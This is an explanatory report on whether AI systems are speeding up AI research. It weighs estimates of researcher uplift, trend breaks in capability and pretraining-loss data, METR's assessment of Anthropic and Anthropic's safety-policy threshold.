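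Until then, the loop depends on AI companies' revenue and their investors' confidence. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can speed up AI progress without any visible effect on the wider economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year, which would leave them dependent on savings or borrowing. If spending merely stopped growing, the stock of chips would still expand for years and the chips would keep getting better. Progress would continue, but without its main source of growth in compute.

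### Memory, power and permits

Investment also can't buy more chips than manufacturers can make. Soto and colleagues name high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, as an increasingly binding constraint. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix dominate its production. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

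Electricity may be harder to expand. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. Since 2024, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten. This implies computing power per watt improves by a factor of only about 1.4 a year. If the power supply stopped growing, computing power could grow no faster than that, even with unlimited money.

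A site with a large power connection and finished permits is therefore worth much more than land without them. Anthropic got around the shortage by using five sites from several developers, so work on all of them could proceed at once. That helps only while suitable sites remain. Residents and local governments can delay or block permits over a data centre's use of power, water or land. More AI labour does little to speed up planning hearings or court cases.

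## How much AI speeds up AI researchers today

Researchers at AI companies already use AI systems every day to build the next ones. Published figures for the effect range from a 20% slowdown to an eightfold increase in the amount of code written, partly because AI has improved and partly because the figures measure different things.

### From a faster task to faster progress

In the earlier example, where coding is half of a researcher's work and AI makes it ten times as fast, the researcher's output rises only 1.8-fold. AI progress as a whole speeds up by even less.

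| What speeds up | Factor |
|---|---|
| A coding task | 10 |
| One researcher's output | 1.8 |
| The laboratory's research effort | 1.4 |
| AI progress | 1.3 |

The last two rows use a rough conversion from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by an AI safety organisation. It assumes that

research effort = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

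Researchers who work 1.8 times as fast on the same chips multiply research effort by 1.8^0.55, or about 1.4. Redwood Research guesses that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest. Faster researchers speed up only the progress that comes from algorithms, so overall progress becomes ⅔ × 1.4 + ⅓, or about 1.3 times as fast. This is the immediate effect, before the remaining ideas get harder to find.

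AI's effect on a researcher's output can be measured in several ways. Redwood Research prefers to ask how much faster a company's employees would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing all their AI tools. If they would have to work twice as fast, the company's researcher uplift is 2. Doubling the number of employees would help much less than doubling their speed. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI can give a larger number, because people do some of that work only when AI makes it easy. The fraction of work that AI does is even harder to convert into uplift, since an AI that does 90% of the work may make a company far less than ten times as productive.

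### Trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took about 20% longer on the tasks where they could use it. Afterwards, they still thought AI had made them about 20% faster, according to a July 2026 analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa.

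The trial tested models that are long out of date, and Kwa attributes part of the result to the developers' inexperience with AI. It also covered maintenance of established software, which differs from AI research. The trial is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

METR then ran a follow-up with newer models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the data suggest that these models speed developers up, but the design no longer gives a reliable estimate of how much, because some developers refused to take part or left out work that they expected AI to speed up.

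Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes her five times as fast on two of them and 10% faster on the other eight, which makes her about 30% faster overall. If she keeps the two tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial, METR measures a speedup of only 10%.

Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer who could do each of three tasks in one hour might instead give them to three agents that work in parallel and take two hours each. Each task then takes twice as long, but she finishes all three in two hours instead of three. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested, and began looking for other methods.

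### What technical staff report

In a survey METR published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive (Cunningham et al.). The participants did many kinds of engineering and research, so the result may not apply to the staff of leading AI companies.

Anthropic's technical staff gave a much higher figure, putting their productivity uplift at about four times. The company published this estimate in April 2026 in the system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview.

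Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a March poll with the same result. In it, 130 employees from research teams compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the work people do only because it now takes little effort. Anthropic still expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower.

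METR had criticised Anthropic's previous staff survey, about the model Claude Opus 4.6, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A better survey would fix those faults, but people might still misjudge their own speed. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated theirs by about 50%. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, a reported uplift of 4 would mean an actual uplift of about 2.7. Nobody knows whether people who use much better tools every day make the same error.

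### Eight times as much code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

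Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code implies for researcher uplift. He stresses that the conclusions are his own and that some of his colleagues disagree. His simplest model is

researcher's output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. He takes β to be one half and assumes that AI helps with nothing except code. Researcher uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

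In this model, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is 1. Kwa finds that σ hardly affects the uplift, even if the two are complements.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers will spend less of their time coding once AI makes it faster. To merge eight times as much code in that reduced time, they would need AI to make coding enormously faster, which would also free many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a modest speed-up per hour is enough to explain the same increase. The implied speed-up of research overall is therefore almost the same in both cases when the increase in code is close to eightfold.

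The uplift depends far more on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa says he is quite unsure of the true share, and chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

He also gives reasons why eight times the code may be worth less than it seems:

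- AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code where mistakes are costly. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.8, Anthropic's increase in code shrinks from 8-fold to 4.4-fold, and researcher uplift falls to about 2.
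- People write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check.
- Researchers may simply enjoy coding with AI and do more of it than is useful.

In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Some of that work may be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But if nobody would have made them by hand, Claude saved Anthropic far less than four years of an engineer's time.

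Redwood Research made a similar argument in October 2025, before Mythos. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people generate so much low-value code.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, and he considers anything below 2 unlikely. But the corrections together could put it lower than that. If AI code is 1.8 times as long as human code, and half of what remains after adjusting for length is nearly worthless, the useful increase is only 2.2-fold and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.5. On the other hand, he assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, his first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

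### What it would take to double the pace

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview presented the fourfold figure as no cause for alarm. Anthropic wrote that AI was still "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that it helped more with engineering than with research judgement. The company estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times larger than it had observed.

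Redwood Research doubts this. By its conversion, if researchers really worked four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require researchers to work about 5.3 times as fast. Redwood Research says a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8 times, still far below 40.

The answer depends heavily on the exponent for researchers' speed. Redwood Research uses 0.55 but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies Redwood's formula to several levels of researcher uplift, with compute unchanged.

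| Researcher uplift | AI progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 40 (ten times the staff's figure) | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

Anthropic's claim that a doubling needs a 40-fold uplift would require an exponent of about 0.25, slightly below Redwood Research's range. The claim is easier to believe if the company privately thinks the real uplift is smaller than 4. If it were 1.55, ten times that would be 15.5, which would double the pace with an exponent of about 0.33. Redwood Research suspects that well-informed employees put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. It complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about the survey's questions or how seriously the company took the answers. If Redwood believed the fourfold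 figure, it would cut its median forecast for fully automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

Kwa uses the same exponent of 0.55 but says a doubling needs an uplift of only about 3.5, because he means a doubling of research effort. Anthropic's statement is about overall progress, including progress from bigger training runs, so the comparable number is 5.3.

He also warns that research can speed up substantially even when AI's contribution is modest. If experimental compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be about five times as high, with AI labour accounting for only a factor of two.

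Anthropic soon raised its own estimate. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks.

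With an exponent of 0.55, research effort doubles at an uplift of 3.5 and overall progress doubles at an uplift of 5.3. Both uplifts are well above Kwa's estimate for the spring. Either Anthropic's researchers gained a lot from AI over the summer, or one of the two calculations is wrong.

### Whether the uplift is enough to sustain acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues compare the staff's figure with the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. From past models, they calculate that gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They assume r is 1, so each point requires about 15% more cumulative research effort. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each point gained raises research effort by more than 15%.

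Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any uplift for engineers. If uplift rose from none to fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

Even 9% is probably too high, because it measures one worker's output rather than research effort. Under Redwood Research's conversion between the two, a fourfold increase in a worker's output raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

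However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If all the uplift came with the last eight points, each of those raised workers' output by 19% and research effort by about 10%, which is still below the threshold but much closer to it. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They call the whole calculation very rough, partly because r is so uncertain.

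### How much of the research AI does itself

Other measures test what AI can do with little human help. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold speedup applies only to this code, so it doesn't mean that research goes 52 times as fast. The task also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which suits AI.

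Favaro and Clark describe a harder test of judgement. They took 129 moments from real work sessions in which an Anthropic researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose better. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. Since the test includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, it can show that models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

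In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

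Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, September 2026) provides the broadest measure so far. Favaro and Wright sorted the company's research work into 378 task categories and estimated how much of it Claude did with only high-level supervision. The share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes this as work that Claude leads.

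This share depends on a threshold of independence, so it can jump when many tasks cross the threshold at about the same time. A 26-fold rise therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. The share also leaves out Claude's help with the other 74% of the work. If the 26% were a share of human hours and Claude took over all those hours, the staff could do about 35% more work. Anthropic made the estimate itself, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

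In an earlier staff study, Anthropic employees described Claude's independence more cautiously. Most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, by which they meant handing over a task without needing to check the result. That is a stricter standard than high-level supervision.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how much the company's researchers use AI agents. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a staff member worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

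These figures measure how much agents are used, not what they achieve. An hour of an agent's time may replace a day of human work or be wasted on a dead end. OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its compute had grown a lot too, which allows more experiments with or without AI.

OpenAI classified the agents' work using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which covers deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every category between January and August, especially for technical help and for monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. The agents' success rate also rose, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

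Less direct evidence suggests that agents have removed some delays. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer questions on one of the main internal channels for technical support. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

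According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share itself is not public, but it must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. AI coding would have used only 1% of research compute in July if the share started at 0.01%, but half if it started at 0.5%, which would leave much less for experiments.

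## Whether AI progress has accelerated, and why

If AI already does much of the research at AI companies, their models should be improving faster than they used to, and several measures suggest that they are. But AI progress also sped up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have contributed much, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up AI research.

### What would count as evidence

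Capability scores can start to rise faster per year for several reasons, and each should leave different traces in the data.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| More compute and staff | Plot scores against these inputs instead of the date. If the old line continues, the inputs explain the change. |
| A new training method | Each company should speed up when it adopts the method, mostly on tasks that suit it. |
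| A change in what people measure | The speed-up should shrink with other benchmarks, other sets of models or consistent dates. |
| AI labour | The speed-up should follow the use of AI in research, remain after allowing for compute and staff, and grow as AI gets more useful. |

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a measurement problem that can be hard to spot. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes. Similarly, the record AI score can start rising faster when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead.

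Inconsistent dating can also make progress seem to accelerate. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year, and an analyst dates each one by its public release. If the analyst then adds an unreleased model two months before it would have come out, the latest 15 points seem to have taken ten months instead of twelve, and the pace appears to rise to 18 points a year.

AI labour is the hardest cause to isolate because it depends on the others. A new training method produces AIs that are better at research, and more chips let a company run more of them. An acceleration could therefore begin with a new method and continue because of AI labour.

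### The break of 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. One of the first two reasoning models, o1-mini, scored nearly 7 points above the previous record, set that June, which is more than a year's progress at the slower rate.

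Time horizons also began to grow faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's updated data, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, down from 7. Epoch AI estimated a smaller speed-up of 40% in time horizons and dated it to October 2024. It dated the break in its own index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Only a few record-setting models determine the April date, so the five-month gap may not mean much, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole acceleration to one release.

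Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted each curve to early data only and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. On three measures (the index, time horizons and a combined mathematics score), two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data don't show whether the pace jumped once or has kept rising.

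The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't trained their models for these conditions. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

A new training method best explains the 2024 break. Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answers. That is often possible in mathematics and programming, which the three measures that sped up mostly cover. Training compute had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, so its overall growth doesn't explain a break in 2024. AI labour can't have been the main cause, since even in early 2025 a leading model completed 50-minute tasks only about half the time.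 But companies also began to use more compute when running their models, and Epoch AI can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new training, because the two came within a few months of each other.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its November 2026 assessment, METR looked for a more recent trend break in data that outsiders don't normally see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and finished at the end of October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

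METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks the uncertainty is wider than this interval, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4. It offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

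Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks unreleased internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than its predecessors, so some of the jump could come from size.

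*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the *current* acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's estimate that as late as March 2026, Claude did only 1% of the company's research work with just high-level supervision. AI could still have helped people with much of the rest, but it was doing very little of the research largely on its own when the acceleration began.

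The public can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. So the public evidence for an acceleration is fairly good, at least on well-defined tasks, but the case that AI caused it depends mainly on METR's judgement.

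### The same speed-up, a year late

nostalgebraist (2024) has a simpler explanation for Anthropic's numbers, suspecting that the company's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun that year, nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by looking at each company separately. The 2024 break in the trend came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If AI labour had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times.

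Epoch AI's scores for public models allow a rough check. The table divides the gain between two models by the time between their releases.

| Developer | Models compared | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
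| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

Each figure depends on only two models, whose scores could be off by several points. Still, Anthropic's pace rose by about 70% after September 2025, while OpenAI's barely changed over a similar period. If AI labour were speeding up the whole industry, OpenAI's pace should have risen too.

However, the data may end too early to show that, because until June 2026 OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. The delayed-training explanation holds only if Anthropic was late to scale up reinforcement learning, since its Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, seven months before the pace changed. Outsiders can't see how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning or when, but METR had access to such figures.

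METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, so METR and nostalgebraist could both be right about that period. They disagree about why the faster pace has lasted.

### How much help a doubling requires

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted parts. The conversion resembles Redwood Research's but gives researchers and experiments equal weight. Cotra puts software progress at two to three times its previous speed. With equal weighting, researchers would have to be working 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of the software speedup.

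Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up a doubled pace takes more and more help. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold uplift from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. People are poor judges of their own speed-up, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But even if the staff overestimate by the same factor as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the true uplift would be about 8-fold.

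This is much higher than Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring. The gap narrows if AI caused only four fifths of the extra pace, as METR guesses. Under Redwood Research's assumptions, software progress would then have to be about 2.2 times as fast instead of 2.5 times, which requires an immediate uplift of about 4.

The growing need for help also suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. If AI labour is sustaining the faster pace, progress should slow back down when that help levels off, even if staff and compute keep growing as usual.

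### OpenAI's pretraining record

In pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies share this measure as a basis for common safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own results as a start.

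OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which is minus the average logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct next token, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37% chance and the model at 0.76 gave it a 47% chance.

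*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's codebase. It fits two straight lines to loss over time, which meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.05 that would have taken more than two years at the old pace now takes about four months.

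The factor of seven is so large partly because pretraining at OpenAI had largely stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025 that scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did more than a year later. Before the stall, loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart. The pace since February is about twice that.

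gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the burst needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems with pretraining, it could apply the stored-up ideas and use the chips it had bought in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

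If the industry's training compute grows fivefold a year and one company's pretraining runs stay the same size for two years, the company falls behind by a factor of 25. If it then caught up in six months, a chart of its progress over time would show a dramatic acceleration, but on a chart of loss against training compute, the new models would lie on the old curve. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures needed to make the second chart.

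The timing is also evidence against AI labour being the main cause of the February break. The models released around then came from research and training in the preceding months, before OpenAI's agents were doing much of the work. Pachocki writes that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in 2027. AI may have contributed more to the models trained over the summer, but so few models have come out since the break that a further change in pace would be hard to detect.

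Measurement could explain some of the curve's shape. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz worries that the scores may not be corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have made the stall look worse than it was. The test set is also small. Ord is concerned that the shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

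Loss also doesn't capture most of the progress between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, despite having nearly the same loss. This supports the view that the 2024 break came from what companies did after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining loss, index scores rose 52% as fast as the record for the whole group. About half of the group's progress therefore came from something other than lower loss, though Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' models.

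### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

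A company can evidently hand most of its coding to AI without its models improving faster. This fits the evidence that coding is only part of research and that faster researchers still have to share the same chips. It also makes METR's result harder to extend from Anthropic to the industry.

A month later, the company's account had changed. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been referring to newer models, or using the term for any contribution by AI to its successors.

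The two statements could also describe the same situation. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year to keep its old pace. AI labour could supply the extra effort and be a major factor in every new model while the capability index stays on a straight line. A steady trend shows only that AI labour's contribution hasn't outgrown the rising difficulty of research, not that the contribution is unimportant.

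### What Anthropic's threshold statement rests on

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the automation of research caused this, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

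Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below 2. Brinsa writes that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

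Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and specifically not on what it had observed from current models.

The statement therefore depends on the word "expect" in the policy, and Anthropic could make it truthfully even if AI had not yet doubled the pace of anything. It is evidence of what a well-informed company thinks will happen, and announcing it has downsides for the company, but it doesn't confirm METR's estimate of what has already happened. Cotra goes further than Anthropic and thinks METR's findings show that the company has already crossed the threshold.

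Part of the disagreement may be over the baseline. METR compares the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress was unusually fast for part of METR's comparison period, the same data could show a doubling by METR's standard but not by Anthropic's.

### Separating AI labour from everything else

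Even with perfect data, there would be no single correct figure for AI's share of the credit, because the inputs to research multiply each other. Suppose AI makes researchers three times as fast while experimental compute doubles. If researchers and compute matter equally, research effort rises by a factor of √3 × √2, or about 2.45. Without AI it would have risen by a factor of 1.41, so removing AI would remove 71% of the increase. But without the extra compute, it would have risen by a factor of 1.73, so AI alone would have produced about half of the increase. An estimate like METR's 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it is based on.

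Whether AI has sped up progress depends on how fast progress would have been without it, given the same chips and staff. The most direct way to find out would be to give randomly chosen research teams an older model for several months and compare their results with those of other teams. This would count discoveries, whereas the trials with software developers counted only finished tasks. It would still understate AI's effect, since the teams with older models would benefit from what the others found. Companies would also be reluctant to slow down their researchers.

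A company could answer much of the question with fewer resources by using its existing records. It could list the improvements that went into its latest model, note how its researchers found each one, and train small models with and without each improvement to measure its contribution. If people found most of the valuable improvements and AI only implemented them faster, that would point to a different bottleneck than if AI had proposed them.

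To rule out compute as the cause, outsiders would need to know how much compute each model used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, and how it scored on a fixed test. They would also need monthly figures for staff, experimental compute and the compute used to run AI systems that do research. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already asked the company to publish leading indicators of AI progress, and objected that the company's argument overlooked a large acceleration before full automation.

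Companies have a commercial reason to keep these figures secret, but most of the tests need only growth rates. Anthropic could publish how much faster its reinforcement learning compute grew after October 2025 without revealing how many chips it used. If that growth jumped just before the scores did, nostalgebraist's explanation would be much better supported. If it stayed steady while Claude's share of the research rose and the scores kept accelerating, AI labour would be much harder to dismiss as a cause.

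## Forecasts of how fast and how far

METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the past year as they had before. Forecasting an intelligence explosion also requires judging whether the feedback loop will become strong enough to sustain itself, when AI will do all the research, and how much progress would follow. How much that progress would change society is a separate question, on which people who agree about AI progress often disagree.

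### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

As described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 15%. They put the recent figure at about 9%. The threshold comes from a condition with three terms:

r × (research effort gained per point) × (points gained from efficiency) > 1

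They set the third term at 6.5, so a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They infer this from how scores rose with training compute, assuming that efficiency and compute are interchangeable. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. With these values, the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The value of r is the easiest to challenge. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency has grown, and using a different one while keeping research effort tripling changes the threshold a lot.

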